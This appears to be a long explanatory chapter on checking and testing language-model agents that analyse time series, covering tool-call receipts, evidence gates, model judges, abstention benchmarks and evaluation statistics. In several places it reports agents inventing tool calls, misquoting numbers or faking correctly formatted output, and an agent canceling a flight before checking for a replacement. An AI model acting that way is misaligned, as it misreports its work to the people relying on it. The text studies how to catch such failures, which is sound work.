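| Max-pressure | 282 | 273 | 266 | 325 | 348 |
| Advanced-CoLight | 275 | 268 | 261 | 304 | 329 |
| LLMLight with ChatGPT-3.5 | 537 | 525 | 501 | 463 | 419 |
| LLMLight with GPT-4 | 275 | 271 | 265 | 319 | 336 |
| LLMLight with LightGPT | 274 | 267 | 260 | 311 | 331 |

Max-pressure is a simple formula that favours directions with long queues and room on the road ahead. Advanced-CoLight is a small neural network trained by trial and error in the simulator. LightGPT is a language model with 13 billion parameters that Lai and colleagues trained on GPT-4's best decisions. They used another network, trained in the simulator, to select those decisions.

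LightGPT cut journey times by 32% to 50% compared with fixed timing, but by only 2% to 5% compared with max-pressure. Its journey times were about a second shorter than Advanced-CoLight's in Jinan and two to six seconds longer in Hangzhou, although Advanced-CoLight also used information from neighbouring junctions. Comparing a traffic agent only with fixed timing will therefore greatly overstate what the language model contributes.

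In the paper's sample decision, LightGPT adds up the queued cars for each signal setting and picks the setting with the most cars (seven), which one line of code could also do. The stronger argument for the language model is that it coped better with unfamiliar conditions. When Lai and colleagues quadrupled the traffic, the neural networks trained in the simulator did worse than max-pressure, but LightGPT still did better than max-pressure.

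The ranking also depends on the objective. In simulation, GPT-4 produced shorter journey times than max-pressure on all five datasets, but longer average waits at junctions on four of them. A city would have to decide which matters more, and perhaps limit the longest wait so that quiet side streets also get a green light.

Later work often gives the language model a smaller role. In *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026), a conventional program proposes signal changes, the language model evaluates them, and a safety filter checks the model's recommendation before it takes effect. The system beat fixed timing and the same kind of predictive control without a language model, again only in simulation. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports using language models to interpret incidents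 and suggest strategies, but doesn't show that they control signals better than conventional methods.

At least one paper reports results from real roads. *Traffic-R1* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter language model small enough to run on a phone-class chip. According to the paper, the model manages traffic signals for more than 55,000 drivers a day, has shortened average queues by more than 5%, and has halved the operators' workload. These are the developers' own figures, but they suggest that a language model can run signals outside a simulator.

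The 5% is harder to interpret, because queues also change with school holidays, roadworks and the weather. The city could switch between the old and new control on randomly chosen days, as with the shop's window display. If the old control was fixed timing, the city should also try max-pressure on some days, because that simple formula might shorten the queues just as much.

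## Checking an answer before it is used

A shop owner who reads that sales are growing by 1.64 a day can't tell whether the agent ran a calculation, or whether the calculation was sensible. An answer can go wrong at four points, and each needs its own check. For each check, the table gives an example of an answer about the shop that fails it.

| Check | An answer that fails it |
|---|---|
| The tool call took place | "I compared each day with the same weekday a week earlier", when the agent made no such comparison |
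| The quoted number matches the tool's output | "The shop sold 980 items in week 3", when the tool returned 960 |
| The method suits the question | "Sales are growing by 1.64 a day", from a straight line through a jump |
| The conclusion follows from the results | "Weekly sales were 820, 820, 960 and 960, so they rise every week" |

Software can do the first two checks by comparing the answer with a log. The last two are harder to automate, and passing the first two is weak evidence that an answer will pass the others. In one answer that Chen, Ni and colleagues examined, the model correctly gave two amplitudes as 14 and 7.29, then concluded that the second was larger.

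### Receipts for tool calls

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system for the first two checks. Whenever the software around the language model runs a tool, it also stores a receipt with these fields:

- an ID, the tool's name, the time and the duration
- a hash of the inputs and another of the raw output (a hash is a short code that changes if the data change)
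- the number of results and the main facts, such as names, dates and prices
- a signature made with a secret key that the model never receives

The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's ID. After writing its answer, it lists its factual claims and labels each one as direct output, an inference, a comparison, information from an outside source, a report that nothing was found, or a claim without evidence. It also names the receipt that supports each claim. For direct output, the software looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the counts and facts. For an inference, it checks only that the premises appear in a receipt. If the model leaves out the list, the software treats the whole answer as lacking evidence. Models left it out of 8% to 15% of answers, depending on the model.

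Basu tested this on 600 correct answers and 1,200 with an inserted error. The table compares receipts with asking the model twice and flagging any differences between the two answers.

| | Receipts | Comparing two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% caught | 38% caught |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 52% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 41% |
| Inference presented as a fact | 82.3% | 55% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 35% |
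| Source that the agent never opened | 78.4% | 48% |
| False alarms on correct answers | 4% | 12% |
| Extra time per answer | 12 milliseconds | 3 to 5 seconds |

Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six kinds of error average 87%, and the two figures should match because the six kinds were equally common. Oddly, 5.8% of the invented calls also went undetected, even though an invented call has no receipt. In the format Basu prints, the signature doesn't directly cover the count or the facts, although Basu claims that changing the count would invalidate the signature. A developer who copies the design should sign every field.

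It is practical to use receipts on every answer, but most of their alarms could still be false. If 10 of 1,000 answers contain an error, a system with these rates would flag about 9 of those 10, along with about 40 correct answers. An alarm should therefore lead to another look at the log rather than an automatic refusal.

The inserted errors were also simple, such as changing a count of three emails to five. Receipts can't detect bad reasoning or a tool that returns wrong data, and Basu excludes both from the system's aims.

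### Matching the right number

A time series makes the second check harder because the same value can occur many times. In the shop series, the shop sold 120 items on ten different days, so a program that only searched the log for "120" would accept "the shop sold 120 items on the first Monday", even though it sold 100 that day. The log therefore has to store each value with its date, unit and series.

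The program also needs a rule for rounding. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) lets the developer choose among exact equality, rounding, equivalent forms such as "5K" for 5,000, and a tolerance that applies only if the text includes a word like "about". The software that displays the answer checks for matches, so the model can't make a number count as verified by typing a check mark. Any number that the model doesn't link to a source stays unverified.

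Under Solatorio's rounding rule, the program rounds both the displayed number and the true one, and accepts the displayed number if the results match. With rounding to whole numbers, it would accept "6.4%" for a true value of 5.7%, because both round to 6. A safer rule would round only the true value and require the text to show exactly that result.

Many of the numbers in an answer aren't in any tool's output. The weekly totals include 820 and 960, but the 17% rise between them comes from a further calculation. If the model does that calculation without a tool, a reader can use the receipt to check only the two totals. A developer can avoid this by requiring the agent to compute every quoted figure with a tool, including simple percentages.

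### How TS-Agent decides that it has enough evidence

Liu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2025), in *TS-Agent*, describe an agent that checks its own evidence before it answers. It uses the *ReAct* loop with some additions:

1. Keyword rules turn the question into a task type, an answer format and a list R of facts that the agent must establish. "In which part of the time series does the anomaly occur?" requires two facts: that there is an anomaly, and whether it lies at the beginning, middle or end.
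2. The language model picks a tool. Every tool is a *typed operator*, which means that it returns a series, a number or a category and never free text.
3. The software adds the result to the evidence log. If C is the set of required facts that the log now supports, the gap is G = R \ C, the facts still missing.
4. The same language model, with a different prompt, plays a critic. It assesses whether the tool was suitable, whether the result is plausible and whether the log contains enough evidence.
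5. When the agent proposes an answer, a final gate checks its format, looks for contradictions in the evidence and confirms that the gap is empty. If any check fails, the agent gets the reasons and continues. If it runs out of steps, it reports a failure and lists what is missing.

In one sample run, the agent had to find the cloudy weeks in two months of hourly solar power data. It first gave both series to an anomaly detector that accepts only one, and the critic explained what input the detector needed. The detector then found very little, because a cloudy week is a long dip rather than an isolated outlier. The critic suggested splitting the data into weeks, and the weekly averages gave the right answer.

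Liu and colleagues ran TS-Agent with gpt-4o-mini, a small model even then, on TimeSeriesExam. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Patterns | Noise | Anomalies | Similarity | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Agent (gpt-4o-mini) | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| o1 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

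A tool for a standard causality test probably explains much of TS-Agent's large lead on causality. On similarity, TS-Agent did worse than all three of these models. The other models' scores came from earlier papers, so differences in prompts and data formats may explain some of the gaps. GPT-5 later did about as well as TS-Agent on a slightly smaller version of the causality test, using only the digits.

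On a second benchmark, TS-Agent was worse than GPT-4 at detecting structural breaks, the kind of change in the shop series, with an F1 of 0.53 against 0.59. On a third, it correctly answered 80.5% of questions about a single series, but language models had scored 78% to 92% on those questions without seeing the data. The questions about two series were a better test. TS-Agent got 57.3% of them right, compared with 53.6% for the best other model and 67% for people.

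These results don't show that the critic or the gate helps. Liu and colleagues didn't report tests of the agent without them, or of gpt-4o-mini on its own, so all of the gains could come from the tools.

### What the gate lets through

Suppose the shop's owner asks TS-Agent whether sales are growing steadily. The keyword rules would probably classify this as a trend question, with the trend's direction as the required fact. The agent's trend tool can return only "up", "down" or "flat", and it might well return "up" for the shop's series. The log would then contain the required fact and no contradiction, so the gate would accept "Yes, sales are growing steadily".

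As designed, the gate confirmed that the log contained a trend direction, but it can't check whether "up" fairly describes one jump. The critic could flag this, but it is the same model that chose the tool, so it may also miss the problem.

A developer could fix this case by adding the weekday comparison to the required facts, but someone has to think of each such rule in advance. If the owner instead asked whether business was picking up, the rules might not classify this as a question about trend. The list of required facts would then be empty, and the gate would detect nothing missing.

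*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a stricter log, but it has the same weakness. The agent can describe only values that its code produced, and can draw conclusions only from claims already in the log, so a reader can trace each conclusion back to the data. In the paper's tests, the evidence shown supported 87.6% of the claims in VeriGraph's answers, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.4 in an ordinary agent loop. But the model writes the descriptions, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the check enforces "provenance, not semantic truth". An agent could describe a slope of 1.64 as "steady growth" even if the growth was uneven, and the description would still pass the check because the code did produce the slope.

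### Can a language model check an explanation?

A second language model could read the explanation and compare it with the data. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 synthetic series with ten kinds of question. A program wrote three explanations for each series. One was correct, one had the right idea but numbers off by up to 15%, and one was wrong, for example because it said that nothing had changed when something had.

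Six models did three tasks without tools: write an explanation, pick the best of three explanations, and label a single explanation as correct, partly correct or wrong. The scores are the shares of correct answers.

| Model | Write | Pick the best | Label one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Near 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
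| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models are much more reliable at judging explanations than at writing them. The comparison favors judging, because random guesses are right a third of the time. If a model can identify the right answer in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/3. For Claude 3 Haiku picking the best explanation, k is about 0.12, well below its 0.31 for writing. After this correction, five of the six models still score higher at picking the best explanation than at writing one, but only four score higher at labeling a single explanation than at writing one. Labeling is the relevant task for an agent, which usually has one answer to check.

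The wording of the explanations may also have helped the judges. The program made the wrong explanations long and hesitant, while the correct ones followed a fixed, confident template, so a judge could have rejected some of the wrong ones without looking at the series. Real agents tend to write their mistakes as confidently as everything else.

Accuracy varies widely between judges. On questions about a shift in the average, Qwen3 8B labeled 91% of explanations correctly and Llama 3.1 8B only 27%. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all six judges and would probably do better, but a developer should still test a judge on explanations with known errors before relying on it.

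A short program could have caught every wrong number in this benchmark. In their benchmark of conversations, Kong and colleagues accordingly use fixed rules to score the numbers, facts and code, and use a model judge only to score the quality of the analysis and the decision.

### Recomputing, repeating and judging

Besides using a judge, a developer can recompute the result with separate code or run the agent several times and see whether the answers agree. Each method misses different errors.

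Recomputing an answer is the best way to find a programming mistake. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a study of deadlines and AI reasoning, separately written programs reproduced the results to within about 10⁻¹⁵. According to the paper, this confirms the calculations but doesn't validate the simulator's physical model. Similarly, any correct program that fits a straight line to the shop series will return 1.64, whether or not a straight line suits the data, and a power-flow solver will confirm a plan even if the grid limits it was given are wrong.

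To test the method as well, the checker has to start from the question. *VADE* (2026) describes a system in which the checker receives the objective and the evidence, but not the original analysis or any earlier attempts. In the shop example, the checker would get the 28 daily figures and the question about growth. If it compared whole weeks, its answer would differ from the original and reveal the problem, but if it also fitted a line, it would repeat the mistake and appear to confirm the original answer.

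Someone should also review how the agent got its result, even when the number looks right. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal questions, notes that grading a submitted number can't reveal whether the agent used a wrong approach. It had to examine 1,971 records of agents' work to find out which method each agent had committed to first.

Repeated runs can detect answers that vary by chance, but not what *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls *self-consistent errors*, where a model gives the same wrong answer in its standard response and in 15 further samples. A majority vote can make a wrong answer more likely. If an agent fits the misleading line in 90% of its runs, and the runs are independent, a majority vote over three runs will choose that line 97% of the time.

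| Way of checking | Good at finding | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts | Invented calls, misquoted numbers | Unsuitable methods, wrong data |
| Same calculation in separate code | Programming mistakes | Unsuitable methods |
| New analysis from the question | Methods that another analyst wouldn't choose | Mistakes that both analysts make |
| Repeated runs | Answers that vary by chance | Mistakes that the agent makes every time |
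| Second model as judge | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Small numerical errors, shared blind spots |

The last three are more useful if the checker is a different model from the agent, although models with similar training may still make similar mistakes. None of these methods will detect that the shop's till has counted some sales twice, because every checker uses the same table.

### Two claims about the shop

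Suppose the agent reports that sales rose 17% in week 3 and that they are growing steadily. The first claim passes all four checks, while the second fails two.

| Check | "Sales rose 17% in week 3" | "Sales are growing steadily" |
|---|---|---|
| The call took place | There is a receipt for the weekly totals | There is a receipt for the straight-line fit |
| The number matches | The totals are 820 and 960, and 140/820 is 17.1% | The slope is 1.64 |
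| The method suits the question | Yes, because each week has the same seven weekdays | No, because a line can't distinguish growth from a jump |
| The conclusion follows | Yes | No, because a positive slope doesn't show that the growth was steady |

The weekday comparison, which showed a single jump, rules out the second claim.

A system with only receipts would mark both claims as verified, and the owner might reasonably trust them equally. A more accurate label for the second would be "calculation confirmed, method not checked". The first claim is safe only as worded. If the agent added that sales rose because of the new window display, the numbers would still match, but they would not show that the display caused the rise.

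### When the agent should decline

Sometimes no answer can pass the checks, and the agent should decline, ask a question or give a narrower answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) lists six situations in which a language model shouldn't simply answer. Each has an equivalent for the shop:

- Nobody knows the answer. The four weeks of sales can't show whether the display or the rival's closure caused the rise.
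- The question contains a false premise, as in "Why did sales fall in week 3?"
- The information is out of date. The owner asks about yesterday, but the table ends last week.
- The answer is a matter of opinion, such as whether 960 is a good week.
- The data lack something essential. The agent can't choose the cheapest order without knowing the cost of unsold stock.
- The request is unclear. "How did weekends do?" could refer to total sales or to their growth.

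An agent may not discover such a problem until it has started work. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, mostly outside time series. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and decline the other. The detail may be visible at the start, such as a missing parameter or tool, or appear only during the run, such as a tool failure or conflicting evidence. A model gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always refuses scores zero.

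The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. How well a model declined was largely unrelated to how well it did the tasks, so upgrading to a stronger model may not help. Some agents acted first and declined afterwards, for example by canceling a flight before finding that no replacement was available. The shop's agent should therefore confirm the stockroom's capacity and the date of the latest sales before it places an order.

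Strict rules about when to answer can make an agent decline too often without preventing every unjustified answer. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a small model with fixed rules of this kind got 43 of 80 business questions right and never gave a wrong number to an answerable question. However, it refused 12 questions that it could have answered and asked for 4 unnecessary clarifications. It also answered 9 unanswerable questions and 12 ambiguous ones.

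An agent should be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose the owner gains $20 from a correct answer, loses $80 from a wrong one and neither gains nor loses if the agent doesn't answer. If the agent is right with probability p, answering is worthwhile only when 20p > 80(1 − p), so p must exceed 80%. For a question that leads to no purchase, 50% might be enough. The developer should estimate p from the agent's record on similar questions, since a model's stated confidence may be unreliable.

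A refusal is more useful if it includes what the agent established and what else it would need to answer. If the owner asks for a forecast for December, the agent could reply that sales have been 960 a week since week 3, that the four weeks of data don't cover the Christmas season, and that it could make an estimate if it had last December's sales.

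## Testing the agent before deployment

To estimate how often the agent will be right for the shop's owner next month, the developer has to test it on a set of questions with known answers, because checking one answer isn't enough. During the test, the agent must have the same tools, prompts and data access that it will have in use. The developer first gets the known answers, then chooses baselines, scores the steps as well as the final answers, repeats the runs and adds up the cost.

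### Where the known answers come from

The developer can simulate the data, run code on real data, or wait for an outcome that nobody knows yet.

In a simulation, the developer chooses the answer first and generates data to match. A program could produce 200 four-week sales series with random noise, half of them with a jump of random size on a random day. The answers are exact, but an unintended pattern in the data can reveal them. If every series with a jump started at 100 sales and every series without one started at 120, an agent could answer from the first value alone. *TraceBench* kept a starting set-up only if at least two different causes were possible from it, and froze all the test data before running any agent.

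Kong and colleagues got the reference numbers for their conversations by running code on real data, which keeps the gaps and oddities that a simulation leaves out. The code can use an unsuitable method, though, so someone has to check it. It also helps to base tests on questions that users really ask. *Generating Expressive and Customizable Evals for Timeseries Data Analysis Agents with AgentFuel* (2026) tested four existing data analysis agents on six natural questions each and reported one correct answer out of 24. Many of the failures were on questions that depended on a state or an incident, which the agents didn't take into account. The paper chose these questions to expose a gap in existing tests, so the result is not a fair estimate of the agents' general ability.

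Test outcomes are hardest to leak when they haven't happened yet. The developer saves a dated copy of the agent's forecast for week 5 and scores it when the week ends. Because this is slow, most developers also run backtests. A shop with 50 products gets 50 outcomes a week, but one public holiday can affect all of them, so they provide much less evidence than 50 independent tests.

### Generating a test from one's own data

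A developer who has data but few questions can have a language model write them. Gwiazda and colleagues built TimeSeriesExamAgent for this purpose:

1. The user describes the aim of the exam and supplies the dataset with a small program to load it.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a question template. This is a Python function that picks a series, fills in the question and calculates which option is correct.
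3. The system runs the template three times to see whether it works.
4. GPT-4o judges whether the question is relevant and unambiguous, and whether answering it requires the series.
5. GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-4o mini answer the same three questions from the template. The template fails if the weaker model scores higher.

Gwiazda and colleagues generated exams from five datasets of medical signals, share prices and weather. On average, 71.5% of templates passed at the first attempt and 79.9% after one revision. Each accepted template cost about $0.09 in model fees, so 40 would cost less than $4. Six models took the exams, with the series shown as charts. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. No Claude model took the exams, because Claude had written them.

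An answer calculated by code can still be arbitrary. One of the paper's sample templates is a question about whether a stock's price trend has strong momentum. The code computes a score from the proportion of days on which the price moved in its main direction, the average length of a run of such days, and the overall price change. It classifies the trend as strong if the score is at least 0.7 and the longest run lasts at least five days. These criteria aren't in the question, so a good analyst who defines momentum differently could be marked wrong. A template for the shop should use a defined quantity, such as the change from the same weekday a week earlier.

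The last filter is also noisy, because three questions are too few to rank two models. If the stronger model gets 50% of questions right and the weaker one 40%, and their mistakes are independent, the weaker model will get more of the three questions right about 25% of the time. In the paper, 17.8% of first attempts failed this filter, so some of them may have been sound.

People who know the field should read the templates before the test. Cardiologists told Gwiazda and colleagues that one exam used the phrase "peak-to-peak QRS", which specialists don't use for heart recordings. Adding one line to the instructions fixed the problem.

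### Baselines and scores for each step

A score of 70% means little until something simpler has taken the same test. Each baseline answers a different question:

| Baseline | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, every time | Whether the test rewards guessing |
| A short script, such as a weekday comparison | Whether the job needs a language model |
| The same model with one prompt and no tools | Whether the agent's loop helps |
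| The agent without the data | Whether the answers depend on the series |
| A person with the same data | Whether the questions are answerable |

Final answers alone also don't show the developer what to fix. To report the shop's jump, the agent has to fetch the right 28 days, allow for the weekly pattern, find the date, calculate the size and word the conclusion. If each of these five steps goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole analysis is correct only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The developer needs a score for each step to find out whether the errors are spread evenly or come from one weak tool.

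The questionnaire that Rechtorík and colleagues used for coding agents is a good starting point. It records whether the agent obtained all, some or none of the data it tried to get, or wrote no code. It also records whether the agent chose the wrong statistical test and whether it made an assumption without evidence, for example that a series was stationary. A program can fill in the first item from the log, but a person or a model must judge the other two.

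Evaluations should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. In one of Gwiazda and colleagues' tests, a small model scored 21.8% on questions about heart recordings when unreadable answers counted as wrong, and 34.6% when they were excluded. Guessing would have scored 34.9%. Training on finance and weather questions in the same format raised the score from 21.8% to 39.7%, with unreadable answers still counted as wrong, so much of the gain probably came from learning to write answers in a readable form.

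### How many questions, and how many runs

An agent that gets 35 of 50 questions right scores 70%, but another 50 questions of the same kind would give a different score. The usual 95% margin for a share p of n independent questions is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.13.

The agent's true rate could therefore plausibly lie between 57% and 83%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out errors, because an agent that is wrong 6% of the time will get 50 out of 50 about once in 22 tests.

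Questions from the same template aren't independent. Gwiazda and colleagues' weather exam had 95 questions built from about 21 templates, with four or five questions per template. GPT-5's score of 54.7% has a margin of error of 10 points if all the questions are treated as independent, but about 21 points if GPT-5 gets the questions from each template either all right or all wrong.

When two agents take the same test, the developer should look at the questions that only one of them answered correctly. Suppose the first agent gets 35 of 50 questions right and the second gets 41. They differ on 12 questions, and the second agent gets 9 of those right. Two equally good agents would split 12 questions at least that unevenly about 15% of the time, so the second agent's lead of 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

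Language models can also give different answers when asked the same question more than once. If an agent has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly and its runs are independent, it will get a given question right in all five runs only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Another agent with the same average might get the same 80% of questions right in every run and always fail on the rest. A developer who runs each question only once can't tell these agents apart. The second is easier to use safely, because the developer can find out which questions not to give it.

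Repeating a question adds less information than adding a new one, because runs on the same question tend to be correlated. If each of n questions is run k times, and two runs on the same question have a correlation of ρ, the test is about as informative as nk/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent questions. With 50 questions, five runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 250 runs are only about as informative as 83 independent questions. It makes sense to use most runs for new questions and repeat enough of them to measure consistency.

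### Whole engineering tasks

Some agents have to clean data, train a forecaster and hand over working code as well as answer questions. *TimeSeriesGym* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects 34 such challenges. Some come from Kaggle, a site that runs machine learning competitions. In others, the agent has to use a time series foundation model from its public code or translate a program from one software library to another.

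The challenges are designed to show a grader how the agent worked. In one, the agent must save its model before and after tuning, so the grader can confirm that the settings changed and the results improved. Another removes values from a dataset to test how the agent handles gaps. Cai and colleagues created several new challenges in two hours with their tools, which suggests a company could add its own.

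The two main scores are the percentages of submissions that are *valid* and *reasonable*. A submission is valid if the grading program can score it. It is reasonable if it beats the median on a competition's public leaderboard or, in the other challenges, if the agent made a genuine attempt instead of inventing output in the right format. With GPT-4.1 and an agent program called AIDE, 57.3% of submissions were valid and 12.5% were reasonable. Reporting only the valid percentage can therefore make an agent look much better than it is.

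Most of the comparisons used a smaller set of six challenges with three runs of each, so each result is out of 18 attempts. OpenAI's o3 made 17 valid submissions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 9. Claude had the largest number of reasonable submissions, but its lead over GPT-4.1 was only 7 to 5. Cai and colleagues also conclude that agents don't improve with more time. GPT-4.1 made 12 valid submissions in 4 hours and 11 in 12 hours, but its reasonable submissions rose from 5 to about 9. Eighteen attempts are too few to show whether the extra time helped. All three models date from early 2025 and are far behind those of late 2026.

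One run of all 34 challenges with GPT-4.1 cost $63, and one run of the six cost $8. A developer should likewise weigh the agent's running cost against the cost of mistakes. Suppose a free script is right 70% of the time, and an agent that costs $0.20 per question is right 80% of the time. If each wrong answer costs the shop $20, the total averages $4.20 per question with the agent and $6 with the script. If a wrong answer costs only $1, the script is cheaper, at $0.30 against $0.40.

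### Can a model pass without the data?

A high score doesn't prove that the agent read the series. In *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write about 8,700 scenarios, each with a program to generate a series. GPT-4 also wrote multiple-choice questions about what would happen if something in the scenario changed. The models tested scored between 78% and 92% on these questions without the series, and giving them the series made almost no difference.

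Merrill and colleagues next wrote questions that compared two series. They removed every question that GPT-3.5 could answer without seeing either series, which was almost half of them. Finally, they added a wrong option to 144 of the remaining questions that matched the right option except for slightly different numbers.

| Questions | GPT-4 with the series | GPT-4 without | People |
|---|---|---|---|
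| One series | 92.3% | 92.6% | Not tested |
| Two series | 52.7% | 51.3% | 67.0% |
| Two series, with a near-copy of the right answer | 28.4% | 28.4% | 61.7% |

Random guessing scores 25%. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and Merrill and colleagues suspect that it could recognize correct answers by their style, until a wrong option had the same style. People's scores show that the series contained the information needed to answer them.

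GPT-4 is obsolete, but new tests can also contain questions that a model can answer without the series. TimeSeriesExamAgent uses GPT-4o to judge whether a question requires the series, but testing a model without the series gives stronger evidence. A developer can give each new question, without the data, to a model that didn't write it, and replace the templates on which that model does clearly better than guessing.

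### Six ways to change the series

Chen, Ni and colleagues carried out a more thorough test of this kind. They tested four systems, TimeOmni-1, ChatTS, Time-MQA and TimeOmni-VL, on a benchmark called COMMON-TSQA. It has 2,600 samples from existing benchmarks, covering six tasks. Each system saw every sample in its original form and after six *input interventions*, which alter or remove the series while the question stays the same:

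| Intervention | What happens to the shop series |
|---|---|
| Shuffle | The same 28 values appear in random order |
| Flat | Every day shows the average, 127.1 |
| Noise | Random values replace the sales, with the same average and spread |
| Swap | A comparable series from another sample takes its place |
| Removed | Only the question and its other text remain |
| Zero | Every day shows 0 |

The next table gives the systems' average scores. The forecasting scores are MASE, where lower is better, and cover only three systems because ChatTS produced no forecasts that could be scored.

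| Task | Original | Shuffle | Flat | Noise | Swap | Removed | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 64.7% | 61.6% | 45.8% | 51.9% | 49.9% | 47.8% | 45.6% |
| Pattern recognition | 58.5% | 49.5% | 25.4% | 47.8% | 54.9% | 53.7% | 25.5% |
| Comparing series | 53.4% | 51.0% | 30.9% | 50.1% | 44.5% | 41.9% | 27.5% |
| Finding causes | 30.7% | 29.1% | 27.1% | 30.1% | 26.5% | 27.0% | 21.7% |
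| Choosing an action | 36.4% | 23.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 24.3% | 26.4% |
| Forecasting (MASE) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 28.8 | 31.4 | 11.1 |

Removing the series lowered the systems' pattern-recognition scores by less than five points. The forecasting systems clearly used the level of the series, since their errors grew more than tenfold without it. But shuffling the history barely increased their errors, and replacing it with a flat line slightly improved the forecasts. The flat line pulled nearly all forecasts towards the historical average, which more often than not improved them for TimeOmni-1 and Time-MQA.

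The time series mattered more for choosing an action, but only for two of the systems. Without it, TimeOmni-1's score fell from 43.4% to 21.1% and TimeOmni-VL's from 49.7% to 27.4%. ChatTS and Time-MQA scored about 26% with the series, and their scores dropped little or not at all without it.

Similar scores can also come from different answers. These are the results for pattern recognition:

| System | Score with the series | Score without | Answers that changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
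|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeOmni-1 | 60.5% | 52.8% | 48.2% | 24.1% | 16.3% |
| ChatTS | 59.9% | 59.2% | 30.5% | 14.1% | 12.8% |
| Time-MQA | 55.1% | 44.0% | 34.7% | 17.6% | 11.9% |
| TimeOmni-VL | 58.4% | 58.9% | 48.0% | 19.7% | 20.4% |

Removing the time series lowered ChatTS's score by less than a point but changed 30.5% of its answers. The series therefore influenced ChatTS, but including it changed answers from wrong to right only slightly more often than from right to wrong. Comparing only the scores with and without the series would have suggested that ChatTS ignored the data.

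Anomaly detection shows why a developer should check an agent's answers as well as its score. Without the series, each of the four systems gave every sample the same label. ChatTS called them all anomalous and scored 54.4%, the share of anomalous samples, while the other three called them all normal and scored the remaining 45.6%. Only 8.8% of ChatTS's answers changed when the series was removed, so it must have called about 91% of the samples anomalous when it had the data. Its original score of 62.5% was only about eight points above what it would get by calling every sample anomalous.

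### Stale answers

Most of these scores compare the new answer with the original correct one, which can be unfair. If every value is 0, two series have the same range, but a system that correctly reports a tie gets no credit. Chen, Ni and colleagues therefore recalculated the correct answers to comparison questions where possible. With this scoring, ChatTS's accuracy under the interventions rose from 30.5% to 68.0%.

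The right answer changed in 327 cases. A system could then give the new right answer, a *stale* answer that was right only for the original data, or some other wrong answer. Of these cases, 233 came from making the series flat or setting it to zero, which produces a tie that is easy to notice. The 67 cases with a swapped series are a better test of whether the system reads the values.

| System | New right answer, all cases | Stale, all cases | New right answer, swapped series | Stale, swapped series |
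|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeOmni-1 | 78.9% | 15.0% | 62.7% | 23.9% |
| ChatTS | 82.9% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 16.4% |
| Time-MQA | 50.8% | 18.0% | 44.8% | 26.9% |
| TimeOmni-VL | 78.0% | 5.5% | 62.7% | 17.9% |

All four systems followed the new data more often than they gave the stale answer. But when the series was swapped, between a third and just over half of the answers were wrong for the data the system had received.

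### Reasons that don't match the data

TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL also write out their reasoning. Chen, Ni and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check the claims in that reasoning against the original series, without showing it the correct answers. A human annotator checked 240 of the claims and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol's labels on 95.8% of them.

Only about half of the claims about the series were *grounded*, meaning the numbers supported them (49.4% for TimeOmni-1 and 50.1% for TimeOmni-VL). Whole explanations were grounded much less often.

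| Share of explanations that passed | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|
| The stated facts match the series | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| The reasoning follows from the stated facts | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| The conclusion agrees with the final answer | 64.0% | 92.2% |

The result in the first row is less surprising because an explanation can make many claims. If each claim has an even chance of being true, an explanation with five independent claims will be free of factual errors only 3% of the time. The last row, which measures whether the conclusion matches the answer, is the easiest to check and the least informative. TimeOmni-VL's conclusion matched its answer in 92.2% of cases, but most of those explanations contained a false or unsupported statement. One of TimeOmni-1's explanations put the highest value at position 72 instead of 100 and argued for option A, which was correct, but the system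 then answered B.

### The same test on an agent with tools

The four systems are time series language models built on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They have no tools, so the results don't apply to an agent that queries a table with code. A tool might make the answer depend more on the data, since a program that calculates weekly totals returns different totals when the sales change. But the agent can still misread the output or guess instead.

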